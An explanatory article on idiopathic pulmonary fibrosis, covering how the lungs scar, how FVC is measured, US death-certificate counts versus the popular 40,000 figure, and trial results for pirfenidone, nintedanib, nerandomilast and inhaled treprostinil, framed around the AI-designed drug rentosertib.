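# Rentosertib and the unmet need in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis

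## What is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and how is its progress measured?

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a progressive, permanent scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It makes breathing harder over months or years, and most people who have the disease die of it. Drugs called antifibrotics slow the formation of scar tissue, but none of them stops the disease. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, has used generative AI to design an experimental pill, rentosertib, that it hopes will do better. The evidence of benefit so far is mostly a change in how much air patients could blow out of their lungs.

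### How the lungs scar

Oxygen enters the blood through the thin walls of the air sacs at the ends of the airways. The cells lining these sacs suffer frequent small injuries from smoke, dust, viruses and other things a person inhales, and in most people the lining repairs itself. *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Tirelli, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) attributes IPF to a failure of that repair. The cells that should multiply and mature into new lining get stuck partway in an abnormal state and release chemical signals, a central one being the protein transforming growth factor beta (TGF-β). These signals draw in fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, and turn them into myofibroblasts, which contract like muscle and lay down large amounts of collagen, the tough fibre in scars.

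Myofibroblasts do the same job in any healing wound and then die off. In IPF, according to *Comorbidities’ Effect on IPF*, they resist dying, so they accumulate and keep adding scar tissue. Researchers have not settled why they persist. Lung researcher Sean Fortier, interviewed by Malcom in *New hope for patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, hypothesized that healthy lung fibroblasts have fail-safe pathways that clear them away after a repair, and that these pathways are faulty or missing in IPF. He noted that mice can clear lung scars unaided.

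As collagen builds up, the lungs stiffen and oxygen crosses into the blood less easily. *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Glass, Grossfeld and colleagues, 2022) links these changes to patients' three main complaints: a dry cough, fatigue, and breathlessness during physical effort.

Tirelli and colleagues write that the evidence now points more to the injured lining than to inflammation as the main cause of the scarring, although immune cells help to sustain it. For decades doctors thought the disease was mainly an inflammation and prescribed steroids and other drugs that suppress the immune system. Randomised trials then showed that a combination of such drugs harmed patients. Genes also contribute in some patients, who carry mutations that shorten telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, so that the lining cells age early and lose the ability to renew themselves.

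### Who gets it, and how it runs

IPF rarely appears before the age of 50. Gonnelli, Eleangovan and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence and survival of interstitial lung diseases in the UK in 2010–2019*, found nearly 12,000 new cases in British general-practice records. The average age at diagnosis was about 75, and almost two thirds of the patients were men. Smoking raises the risk, but more than a third of these patients were non-smokers. Most cases came from broad diagnostic codes, so the count probably includes some people with other kinds of lung scarring.

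Doctors can easily mistake the early symptoms for heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (the common smokers' lung disease). *Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Sauleda, Núñez and colleagues, 2018) describes cases in which doctors first blamed one of these for patients' breathlessness, sometimes for up to five years. A doctor who listens to the chest hears crackles. Diagnosis depends on ruling out known causes and on a CT scan, which shows patchy scarring, distorted lung tissue and clusters of small holes called honeycombing. If the scan leaves doubt, specialists may examine a sample of lung tissue.

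The course of the disease varies widely. Some patients lose lung function quickly, others slowly, and some have stable periods between sudden drops. Lasting stability is uncommon. *Antifibrotic therapy for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Maher and Strek, 2019) cites a single-centre study of daily home measurements in which only 8% of patients remained stable over a year. No test at diagnosis reliably separates fast decliners from slow ones. This is a problem for small trials, because a few fast decliners in one group can shift its average.

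The most feared event is an acute exacerbation, a sudden and often fatal worsening of breathing, with new cloudy patches in both lungs on the CT scan. An infection or inhaled stomach contents may trigger one, but doctors often find no cause. Sauleda and colleagues report that 10 to 20% of patients have an exacerbation each year. The rate is much lower among people with milder disease. In the placebo groups of INPULSIS, a pair of year-long trials of the antifibrotic nintedanib, Maher and Strek report an exacerbation in only 2.8% of the patients who began with well-preserved lung volume. Very few exacerbations will therefore occur in a trial that enrols such patients for a few months.

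### Survival after diagnosis

Published figures for median survival range from about two to five years. *Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Mortality by Industry and Occupation* (Mazurek, Syamlal and Weissman, 2025) gives a median of three to five years. *Clinical Characteristics and Survival of Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports a lower median of 29 months in a group of 188 Serbian patients.

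*Prognosis of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without anti-fibrotic therapy* (Khor, Ng and colleagues, 2020), the largest review of patients who took no antifibrotic, pooled 170 studies. In studies that followed patients for one to two years, 12% died, compared with 38% in studies of two to five years and 69% in studies of five years or more. Mean survival was four years, although that figure comes from only two studies with ten years of follow-up. Most patients are old, so some would have died in that time even without the disease. Gonnelli and colleagues allowed for this by matching each patient with people of the same age and sex from the same practice. After five years, 39% of the patients were alive, compared with 71% of the matched group.

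Much of the variation in death rates between studies comes from which patients they include. Trials tend to admit people with mild or moderate disease and few other illnesses, while clinics see everyone, including people close to death. In the review by Khor and colleagues, 7% of untreated patients in trials died within one to two years, compared with 14% in clinic-based studies. Diagnostic rules also seem to matter. Over the same period, 7% of patients died in studies that applied the 2011 international guideline and 18% in studies with looser definitions. But all the studies with looser definitions were clinic-based, so the effect of diagnostic rules is hard to separate from the effect of patient selection.

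Survival figures also depend on when the patients lived and the point from which survival is measured. *Historical eye on IPF* reports that the death rate at an Italian referral centre fell by about 40% from 2012 onwards. The later patients had better-preserved lungs at the start, and more of them took antifibrotics. The Serbian patients survived a median of 29 months from diagnosis but only 9 months from their first dose of an antifibrotic, because they began treatment late.

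Comparisons of treated and untreated patients can also mislead. *Comorbidity burden and survival in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* describes a registry of 3,580 patients in which median survival was 66 months with antifibrotics and 36 months without. But patients have to live long enough to start a drug, and counting the wait before the first dose as time on treatment makes the drug look better than it is. *Antifibrotics and mortality in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* finds that many studies of this kind did not correct for this error, called immortal time bias. The 30-month difference between the registry groups therefore does not measure the drugs' effect.

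### Forced vital capacity and the other measures

IPF trials usually track the disease by measuring forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, in millilitres. A scarred, stiff lung cannot hold as much air as a healthy one, so FVC falls as the scarring spreads.

The test uses a spirometer, which records the volume of air passing through a mouthpiece. *Acute Effect of Submaximal Exercise on Respiratory System Impedance in Healthy Adults* describes the routine under the joint American and European standard of 2019. The person sits, wears a nose clip, breathes in as far as possible, then blows out hard and fast and keeps going for at least six seconds. The tester asks for at least three good attempts and usually records the best.

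Attempts differ even within one sitting. *New spirometry recommendations from the Brazilian Thoracic Association* reserves the top quality grade for tests in which the two best blows agree to within 100 mL, and gives a C when they differ by just under 200 mL. Readings also vary from day to day. In *Variability of forced vital capacity in progressive interstitial lung disease*, Veit, Barnikel and colleagues (2020) gave spirometers to 47 patients with scarring lung diseases and analysed daily home readings from 40, including 17 with IPF. Over four weeks, the typical patient's readings varied by 5.9% around their own average, or roughly 140 mL at the group's mean FVC of 2.4 litres. Readings from ten IPF patients in *A home monitoring program including real-time wireless home spirometry* varied by a similar amount, about 130 mL.

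Spirometry is more precise when trained staff supervise it. In INMARK, another nintedanib trial, the uncertainty around the yearly rate of decline was about three times as large with home readings as with clinic readings, according to *Home spirometry in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

Maher and Strek report that untreated patients in trials lose an average of 150 to 200 mL of FVC a year. Placebo patients in INPULSIS lost more, about 224 mL a year, and those who started with nearly normal FVC lost as much as those who started lower. *Long‐term treatment with nintedanib in Asian patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that Asian patients on placebo in the same trials lost 218 mL a year, which gives some reason to expect similar losses in trials in China. Because of day-to-day variation, a single patient's FVC can change in a week by more than half the amount typically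 lost in a year.

Researchers often report FVC as a percentage of the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age and build. *Lung function trajectories in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that this percentage fell at a roughly constant rate, averaging 2.8 points a year, in an American registry that included many patients on antifibrotics. The percentage can hide early damage because some people are well above 100% before they become ill, so a patient at 90% may already have lost a good deal of FVC.

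Three other measures appear alongside FVC in trials:

- Diffusing capacity is a test of how readily gas passes from the air sacs into the blood, which the laboratory measures with a trace of carbon monoxide.
- The six-minute walk is the distance, in metres, that a patient can cover on foot in six minutes.
- A cough score is the patient's own rating of the cough, either from a questionnaire or, as in the study by Veit and colleagues, from a mark on a 10 cm line.

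### What a trial can show

If a patient blows out 50 mL more air three months after starting a new drug, the drug may have helped, or the second test may have fallen on a good day. The patient may also have become better at the test or tried harder out of hope, since FVC depends on effort. A placebo-controlled trial accounts for these possibilities by randomly assigning patients to the drug or a dummy pill, ideally without patients or staff knowing who gets which. Good days, practice and hope then affect both groups alike, and the difference between the groups is the drug's estimated effect. If the drug group loses 100 mL in a year and the placebo group loses 200 mL, the estimated effect is 100 mL, even though both groups got worse. In IPF trials, many patients in both groups also keep taking an approved antifibrotic as background therapy, and the trial then tests what the new drug adds.

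An estimated effect depends partly on which patients happened to enrol. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result. For example, *Efficacy and safety of nintedanib in patients with advanced idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that the INPULSIS placebo patients had lost an average of 78.8 mL of FVC after 12 weeks, with a standard error (the expected chance error of the average) of 11.3 mL. The interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average, so it runs from a loss of 57 mL to one of 101 mL.

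That interval is narrow because the placebo group had 423 patients. The standard error equals the spread between individual patients divided by the square root of their number, so the spread here was about 230 mL. With 20 patients, the standard error would be about 51 mL, and the interval around the same average would run from a loss of 180 mL to a gain of about 20 mL. A comparison of two groups of 20 is even less precise because both averages are uncertain. The difference between them could be off by about 140 mL in either direction, nearly twice the loss that a trial drug would be meant to prevent over 12 weeks.

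Multiplying a 12-week change by four is also an unreliable way to estimate the change over a year. The same placebo patients had lost 79 mL by week 12 and 106 mL by week 24, so they lost only about 28 mL in the second 12 weeks.

This is why drug developers work in stages. A Phase 2a trial is a small, early trial in patients that mainly tests safety and dose. It can suggest a benefit but not establish one. A Phase 3 trial is larger and usually longer, and tests whether the drug works well enough for regulators to approve it.

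Even Phase 3 trials in IPF are seldom designed to test whether a drug prevents deaths, because that would take thousands of patients. At the rate Khor and colleagues found in trials, about seven of 100 patients on placebo would die in a year or slightly more. FVC changes in nearly every patient, so researchers use it as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients, such as survival. Patients whose FVC falls faster tend to die sooner, but FVC is an imperfect surrogate. Emphysema, which many smokers with IPF also have, can keep FVC deceptively high while the scarring advances. Tirelli and colleagues also caution that patients whose FVC has stabilised do not always feel less breathless.

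## How many people does the disease kill?

Doctors in the United States record IPF on about 22,600 death certificates a year, and name it as the underlying cause of death on about 13,000 of them. Patient organisations and news articles often give a figure of 40,000 deaths a year. The origin of that figure is unclear, and it is probably too high.

### The figure of 40,000

The number was circulating by August 2014, when North (2014) reported in *Raising awareness of covert killer* that pulmonary fibrosis kills an estimated 40,000 people a year, about as many as breast cancer or prostate cancer. Pulmonary fibrosis means scarring of the lungs from any cause, and IPF is only one of more than 200 types. North quoted an official of a patient group, the Coalition for Pulmonary Fibrosis, but gave no source for the number.

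Later versions apply it to IPF alone. Lee (2021), in *The Deadly Lung Disease You've Probably Never Heard Of*, wrote that as many as 40,000 Americans die from IPF each year. Lee is a lung specialist who advises the Pulmonary Fibrosis Foundation, a patient charity. The line under the Scientific American article's headline attributes the same 40,000 deaths to pulmonary fibrosis as a whole. The Pulmonary Fibrosis Foundation (2025) has also used the figure for IPF, right after an estimate of 50,000 new cases a year that covers all pulmonary fibrosis. Neither Lee nor the foundation gives a source. Perhaps people began to quote an estimate for the whole group as if it were for IPF, but no document shows this happening.

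Researchers' estimates were much lower. Sauleda and colleagues cite 13,000 to 17,000 IPF deaths in the United States for 2014, the year of North's article.

### What death certificates show

On a death certificate, a doctor or coroner lists the diseases that led to the death. The underlying cause is the one that started the fatal sequence, and the others are contributing causes. The distinction matters in IPF because patients are old and often have other serious illnesses. Sauleda and colleagues describe an American study in which about 60% of IPF patients died of respiratory failure, 8.5% of cardiovascular disease and 2.9% of lung cancer. If a patient with IPF dies of a heart attack, the doctor may reasonably list IPF as a contributing cause or leave it out.

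Mazurek and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 67,843 deaths in 2020–2022, or about 22,600 a year, in which IPF appeared anywhere on the death certificate. IPF was the underlying cause in 38,869 of them, or about 13,000 a year, and a contributing cause in the rest. Two thirds of the people who died were 75 or older. The study covered only people aged 15 and over whose records included a coded industry and occupation, but these made up 97% of death records for that age range, so the restriction can have excluded only several hundred IPF deaths a year.

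A newer study covers other interstitial lung diseases as well as IPF. These diseases inflame or scar the tissue around the air sacs. In *Interstitial Lung Disease in the United States*, Grover, Jain and colleagues (2026) counted 22,849 deaths in 2024 with one of four diagnostic codes as the underlying cause. The codes leave out some interstitial lung diseases, including sarcoidosis and hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an immune reaction to inhaled particles such as mould.

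This total is close to the CDC's 22,600 only by coincidence, because the CDC figure counts every mention of IPF. The two sources can be compared directly on underlying causes of death for 2020–2022. The yearly figures from Grover and colleagues add up to 62,317 deaths, and the CDC's 38,869 IPF deaths are about 62% of that. If the share was similar in 2024, IPF was the underlying cause of roughly 14,000 deaths that year. Even the total for the whole wider group is well below 40,000.

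### How wrong the certificates could be

Death certificates miss some IPF deaths because doctors mistake the disease for another. Mazurek and colleagues note that a diagnosis of IPF also depends on access to specialists and chest CT scans. Differences in access may partly explain why the recorded death rate in the CDC study was 8.2 per 100,000 among white Americans but 2.5 among Black Americans. Grover and colleagues found a similar gap, and their possible explanations include access to specialist care, coding practices, and real differences in which lung diseases people have.

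Death counts can also include people who did not have IPF, because the international codes for causes of death have none for IPF alone. The code usually used, J84.1, covers "other interstitial pulmonary diseases with fibrosis", which can include scarring with a known cause. Mazurek and colleagues tried to correct for this by excluding death certificates that also listed a condition linked to other kinds of fibrosis, which removed 3,033 of 70,876 certificates (4.3%). This correction works only if the doctor recorded the other condition, so a patient whose lungs scarred because of an unrecognised reaction to mould would still be counted.

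The two errors partly cancel out, but these data don't show which is larger, because the CDC researchers did not check the certificates against medical records. For the popular figure of 40,000 American deaths a year to be right, doctors would have to leave IPF off the certificates of more than four in ten people who died with it, even if every recorded case was genuine. If the figure counts only people whom IPF killed, as the usual wording suggests, doctors would have to fail to name it as the underlying cause in about two thirds of cases. The certificates alone cannot rule out so many omissions, but that is a lot to assume for a figure with no known source.

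Differences in how European countries diagnose and code the disease may greatly affect how many deaths they record. Gonnelli, Bonifazi and Hubbard (2024), in *Mortality trends in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in Europe between 2013 and 2018*, counted 104,767 deaths with J84.1 as the main cause in 24 countries over six years, or more than 17,000 a year. After adjustment for age and sex, the rate was 11.1 per 100,000 in Ireland, 9.0 in the United Kingdom, 3.4 in Germany and 0.4 in Bulgaria. Smoking, genes and working conditions vary across Europe, but they seem very unlikely to explain a nearly 28-fold difference. Some countries probably miss most of their cases, and others may use the code loosely.

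The choice of codes also seems to differ between Europe and the United States. When Gonnelli, Bonifazi and Hubbard widened their count from J84.1 to all the J84 codes, the European death rate rose by about 18%. In the United States, the wider group of codes included about 60% more deaths in 2020–2022 than the CDC's IPF count. The two comparisons use slightly different rules, but the gap suggests that American doctors choose vaguer labels more often than European doctors do. Some of the deaths under those labels may be from IPF, but even counting all of them would bring the American total to only about 21,000 underlying-cause deaths a year.

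### The trend since 1999

Grover and colleagues found that recorded deaths from the group of diseases they studied doubled in 25 years, from 11,358 in 1999 to 22,849 in 2024. Most of that increase comes from a larger and older population. The number of Americans aged 65 and over, the people who get scarring lung diseases, grew from about 35 million to more than 60 million in that time.

Researchers separate the effect of ageing from other changes by calculating an age-adjusted rate, the number of deaths per 100,000 people that would occur if the population still had the age mix of the year 2000. This rate rose by about a fifth, from 4.2 to 5.1. Selected years from the series show when it rose:

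| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people | Age-adjusted rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 11,358 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 2003 | 12,699 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2004 | 14,975 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2014 | 18,023 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 2019 | 21,221 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 2020 | 19,530 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| 2024 | 22,849 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The age-adjusted rate was the same in 2024 as in 2004. Grover and colleagues fitted trend lines to the whole series and estimated that the rate rose by 2.3% a year until 2004 and by only 0.4% a year after that. Deaths jumped by 18% between 2003 and 2004. A slowly progressing disease is unlikely to become that much deadlier in one year, so part of the early rise probably reflects a change in diagnosis or coding. The rate dipped in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Grover and colleagues suggest that doctors may have attributed some of these deaths to the virus, but they could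 not test this with their data.

Older data also show a rise. National Jewish Health's *Pulmonary Fibrosis on the Rise* cites a study of American death certificates in which the age-adjusted IPF death rate rose by 28% in men and 41% in women from 1992 to 2003. The rate in 2003 was 50.8 per million people, or about 15,000 deaths. (Sauleda and colleagues give this rate as 50.8 per 100,000, which is ten times too high.) In Europe, according to Gonnelli, Bonifazi and Hubbard, the adjusted death rate rose by about 1.7% a year between 2013 and 2018, and fastest among people over 85.

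Comparing separate studies is less reliable than following a single series. Mazurek and colleagues report an IPF death rate of 7.1 per 100,000 for 2020–2022, and an earlier study found about 5.4 for 2017. The CDC researchers say that different methods and better diagnosis could explain part of the apparent increase. The rate in the series from Grover and colleagues hardly changed over the same period, which also suggests a difference in method.

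### No fall after the drugs arrived

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first two antifibrotics, nintedanib and pirfenidone, in 2014. The age-adjusted death rate did not fall over the next few years, as it might have if the drugs had sharply reduced deaths nationwide. It stayed at 5.0 in 2015 and 2016 and rose slightly to 5.2 by 2018. The trend analysis found only one change of direction, in 2004.

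Grover and colleagues warn against reading this as a failure of the drugs. Death records contain nothing about who took an antifibrotic, for how long, or how ill they were when they started. Regulators first approved the drugs only for IPF, but the count includes other diseases, which would dilute any benefit in the figures. National figures would also barely change if few patients took the drugs or many stopped early, even if the drugs worked well for those who stayed on them. Trials and studies that follow individual patients are a better test of whether the drugs prolong life.

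There are two further reasons to expect little change in the yearly number of deaths. Better diagnosis could hide a real improvement by adding deaths that doctors would once have attributed to something else. And a drug that slows a fatal disease without curing it mostly postpones deaths, so the number would dip at first, then climb back towards its old level as patients died later, unless they lived long enough to die of something else.

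### How many people live with IPF

Estimates of the number of patients in the United States differ by a factor of two or more. Genentech, which sells pirfenidone, gives about 100,000 on its page *Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*. Lee's article gives more than 200,000, based on research estimates that one in 200 Americans over 70 has the disease. The one-in-200 figure probably comes from a study, described by Sauleda and colleagues, of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The study found 494.5 cases per 100,000 people in 2011, almost exactly one in 200, but it covered people aged 65 and over.

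That rate is at the high end. Grover and colleagues cite American estimates of 14 to 63 cases per 100,000 people of all ages, which would mean between 46,000 and 210,000 patients today. Much of the range comes from how researchers define a case. A search of insurance records for a diagnostic code finds more patients than a search that also requires a suitable scan or tissue sample, and some of the extra patients have a different disease. The Medicare figure had more than doubled since 2001, when it was 202.2 per 100,000, while the rate of new diagnoses levelled off.

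These estimates give another way to check the figure of 40,000 deaths. If half of patients die within three years of diagnosis, and the risk is the same every year, about 21% die each year. If half die within five years, about 13% do. With 100,000 patients, that would mean 13,000 to 21,000 deaths a year from all causes, close to the death certificate counts. With 200,000 patients, it would mean 26,000 to 41,000. So 40,000 is arithmetically possible, but only with a high estimate of the number of patients and a low estimate of how long they live, and it would include patients who died of something else.

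Worldwide figures are even less reliable. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account of the rentosertib trial, says that more than 3 million people have the disease. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, says about 5 million, as does *Stark Facts about Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from the British charity Breathing Matters. The basis of both numbers is unclear. They can't be checked against the Global Burden of Disease project, the usual source for such worldwide counts, because it does not report IPF separately from other interstitial lung diseases and sarcoidosis.

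With a world population of about 8.2 billion, 3 million patients would mean 37 cases per 100,000 people, and 5 million would mean 61. The higher rate is almost at the top of the American range. It is also above the British rate, since the charity's own list gives just over 30,000 British patients, or roughly 45 per 100,000. Britain has one of the highest recorded IPF death rates in Europe and a much older population than most of the world, so the global rate should be lower than the British one. A study in Hokkaido, Japan, which Sauleda and colleagues cite, found only 10 cases per 100,000. Worldwide, that rate would mean about 800,000 patients.

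Death estimates also suggest that fewer people have IPF. If 5 million people had it and 13 to 21% of them died each year, it would kill between 650,000 and a million people annually. With 3 million patients, it would kill at least 390,000. Grover and colleagues cite an estimate of about 170,000 deaths worldwide in 2019 from all interstitial lung diseases. That estimate is surely too low for countries where few people ever have a CT scan, since the Global Burden of Disease figures that Sauleda and colleagues quote show a death rate about 150 times higher in Japan than in Burkina Faso. Even so, 5 million looks like an overestimate, and 3 million may be too.

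## What do the approved drugs achieve, and what do they leave undone?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved three drugs for IPF: pirfenidone and nintedanib in 2014, and nerandomilast in 2025. In the main trials, patients on a full dose of one of these drugs lost a third to a half less FVC over a year than patients on placebo. They still lost FVC, and no single trial proved that any of the drugs prolongs life. A fourth drug, inhaled treprostinil, has succeeded in two Phase 3 trials, and the FDA is now reviewing it.

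### Pirfenidone

Patients take pirfenidone as pills three times a day. Novara, Chirulli and colleagues (2026) write in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* that it reduces collagen and TGF-β production and slows fibroblast multiplication. But Richeldi, Azuma and colleagues (2023) describe its mechanism as unknown in *Design of a phase III, double-blind, randomised, placebo-controlled trial of BI 1015550*.

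The first large trials of pirfenidone outside Japan had mixed results. Noble, Albera and colleagues (2011) reported two 72-week trials in *Pirfenidone in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (CAPACITY)*. In one, FVC fell by 8.0 percentage points of the predicted value on the drug and by 12.4 on placebo. In the other, it fell by 9.0 and 9.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA asked for another trial before it would approve the drug.

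*A phase 3 trial of pirfenidone in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (King, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) describes the ASCEND trial, in which 555 patients received pirfenidone or placebo for 52 weeks. The pirfenidone group lost an average of 235 mL of forced vital capacity and the placebo group 428 mL, a difference of 193 mL.

Both losses in ASCEND look very large next to the 224 mL that placebo patients lost in the INPULSIS trials of nintedanib, probably because the ASCEND average counted patients who died as having an FVC of zero. About 7% of the placebo group died, and if each death counts as a loss of two and a half to three litres, deaths add roughly 200 mL to the group's average loss. The 193 mL difference would then reflect both slower scarring and fewer deaths, and would not show that pirfenidone protects FVC better than the other drugs do.

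In ASCEND, about 17% of patients on pirfenidone died or lost at least 10 percentage points of predicted FVC, compared with 32% on placebo. Over the year, 23% of the pirfenidone group lost no FVC, compared with 10% of the placebo group.

Nausea affected 36% of patients on pirfenidone and 13% on placebo, and rashes affected 28% and 9%. The drug also makes skin burn more easily in sunlight. About 14% of the pirfenidone group stopped treatment because of side effects or other medical problems, compared with 11% of the placebo group. Breathlessness scores did not clearly differ between the groups.

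### Nintedanib

Nintedanib, a capsule that patients take twice a day, blocks the receptors for three growth factors. Novara and colleagues explain that this stops fibroblasts from multiplying, moving into damaged tissue and turning into myofibroblasts.

The main evidence for nintedanib comes from INPULSIS-1 and INPULSIS-2, two identical 52-week trials with a total of 1,066 patients, none of whom took pirfenidone. Richeldi, du Bois and colleagues (2014) published both in *Efficacy and safety of nintedanib in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. In the first trial, patients lost 115 mL of FVC a year on nintedanib and 240 mL on placebo, a difference of 125 mL (95% confidence interval 78 to 173). In the second, they lost 114 mL and 207 mL, a difference of 94 mL (45 to 143). The similar results from two separate trials are strong evidence that the drug slows the disease by about half.

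The effect on acute exacerbations was less consistent. Patients on nintedanib went longer before their first exacerbation in INPULSIS-2 but not in INPULSIS-1.

Diarrhoea is nintedanib's main drawback, affecting more than 60% of patients on the drug and about 18% on placebo. Most cases were mild or moderate, and fewer than 5% of patients stopped nintedanib because of diarrhoea. About 19% of patients on nintedanib and 13% on placebo stopped treatment because of an adverse event of any kind (any medical problem during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it). Nintedanib can also raise liver enzymes, so doctors check patients' blood regularly.

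### Nerandomilast

Nerandomilast, also a twice-daily pill, blocks phosphodiesterase 4B, an enzyme that breaks down a messenger molecule called cyclic AMP (cAMP). As a result, cAMP builds up in the cell. The lung researcher Sean Fortier told Malcom that in his group's laboratory work, more cAMP made fibroblasts produce less collagen and then die off. Older IPF drugs did not have this effect.

Drugs that block every form of phosphodiesterase 4 often cause nausea and vomiting, possibly because they act on the D form. According to Richeldi and colleagues, nerandomilast is about ten times as selective for the B form as for D.

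Boehringer Ingelheim, which also makes nintedanib, tested nerandomilast in FIBRONEER-IPF. The trial enrolled 1,177 patients in 36 countries and assigned them to 9 mg, 18 mg or placebo twice a day. About 78% kept taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. The trial excluded anyone who was taking both of those drugs or had had an acute exacerbation in the previous three months.

AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025) reports that over 52 weeks, FVC fell by an average of 184 mL in the placebo group, 139 mL in the 9 mg group and 115 mL in the 18 mg group. Compared with placebo, the higher dose reduced the loss by 69 mL (95% confidence interval 30 to 107) and the lower dose by 45 mL (6 to 83). Richeldi and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a difference of 74 mL. Both observed differences were smaller than that, although both intervals include it.

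Nerandomilast reduced losses by a similar amount in patients already on nintedanib. Those who added 18 mg of nerandomilast lost 119 mL, compared with 192 mL for those who added placebo. Among patients who took neither older drug, the losses were 79 mL with nerandomilast and 149 mL with placebo.

In these subgroups, patients on nintedanib plus placebo lost more FVC than patients on placebo alone, and much more than the 114 or 115 mL that nintedanib patients lost in INPULSIS. These comparisons don't show that nintedanib had stopped working, because background therapy wasn't assigned at random and doctors are more likely to prescribe it to people whose disease is advancing. Patients who volunteer for a trial of an additional drug may also be those whose first drug is working poorly. Still, their loss shows how fast some people decline on standard treatment.

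### The interaction with pirfenidone

Pirfenidone lowers the level of nerandomilast in the blood by about half. In patients who took both drugs, nerandomilast slowed the loss of FVC at the 18 mg dose but not at 9 mg.

Oldham, Azuma and colleagues (2026), in *Nerandomilast in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, returned to the question with data from the trial's full follow-up. Patients had stayed on their assigned treatment after week 52 until the last person to enrol had finished, so they were observed for about 16 months on average. The researchers looked at how soon patients had an acute exacerbation, went into hospital with a breathing problem, or died. They reported the results as hazard ratios, which compare the rate of these events in two groups. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.66 means a rate about a third lower.

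| Background therapy | Exacerbation, hospital stay or death: hazard ratio with 18 mg (95% confidence interval) | Death alone: hazard ratio with 18 mg (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 (0.35 to 1.10) | 0.26 (0.07 to 0.91) |
| Nintedanib | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.64) | 0.64 (0.30 to 1.37) |
| Pirfenidone | 1.28 (0.77 to 2.12) | 1.12 (0.51 to 2.47) |
| All patients | 0.99 (0.75 to 1.31) | 0.66 (0.41 to 1.08) |

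Nerandomilast looks best in patients on no other drug and worst in those on pirfenidone. The halved blood level may explain part of this difference, but it cannot easily explain all of it. An 18 mg dose taken with pirfenidone should produce about the same blood level as 9 mg taken alone, and patients who took 9 mg alone had a hazard ratio of 0.47 for the combined outcome. Chance could account for much of the pattern, because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, only 262 patients took no background therapy, and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons. For now, the interaction is a well-established reason to avoid the 9 mg dose in patients on pirfenidone, but only weak evidence that the full dose is harmful or ineffective for them.

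The difference in FVC between the groups also grew with longer follow-up. By week 76 the placebo group had lost 262 mL and the 18 mg group 138 mL, a difference of 124 mL (76 to 173). That is almost twice the difference at week 52, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because only 650 patients had a test at week 76 and the two analyses handled missing values differently. The main analysis assigned a poor FVC value to patients who died, while the later one assumed that patients with a missing test would have followed their group's trend.

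Diarrhoea was again the most troublesome side effect, and nintedanib made it worse. It affected 62% of patients who took 18 mg of nerandomilast with nintedanib, compared with 28% of those who took the same dose alone and 24% of those who took it with pirfenidone. About 13% of patients on 18 mg with nintedanib stopped nerandomilast because of diarrhoea, and 23% stopped it because of an adverse event of any kind. Among patients on no background therapy, slightly fewer stopped on 18 mg (9%) than on placebo (13%). Nerandomilast alone therefore seems easier to tolerate than either older drug, and much easier than its combination with nintedanib.

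The FDA approved nerandomilast as Jascayd in October 2025. Britain's regulator approved it in July 2026, according to *Boehringer Ingelheim’s Jascayd approved by MHRA for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Everson, 2026).

### Inhaled treprostinil

Doctors already prescribe treprostinil for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, including in patients whose lungs are scarred. It also raises cAMP in fibroblasts, but by making the cells produce more of it. A trial in patients with both conditions suggested that those on treprostinil kept more of their FVC, and the drug's manufacturer, United Therapeutics, then ran two trials in IPF.

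The treatment is demanding because patients inhale a mist from a nebuliser four times a day, working up to 12 breaths each time. About three quarters of the patients in both trials also took an older antifibrotic.

TETON-2 enrolled 593 patients in Asia, Australia, Europe and South America. *Inhaled Treprostinil for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) reports that patients lost a median of 50 mL of FVC over a year on treprostinil and 136 mL on placebo, with an estimated effect of 96 mL (95% confidence interval 52 to 139). TETON-1 enrolled 598 patients in the United States and Canada. The median losses there were 43 mL on treprostinil and 196 mL on placebo, with an estimated effect of 130 mL (82 to 178), according to Nathan, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *Phase 3 Trials of Inhaled Treprostinil for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The estimated effects differ from the gaps between the medians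 because the researchers calculated them by comparing patients across the two groups, which limits the influence of extreme values.

Patients on treprostinil also had fewer episodes of clinical worsening, defined as death, a hospital stay for a breathing problem, or a fall of at least a tenth in percent predicted FVC. In TETON-1, 32% of patients on the drug had an episode, compared with 45% on placebo. In TETON-2, the figures were 27% and 39%.

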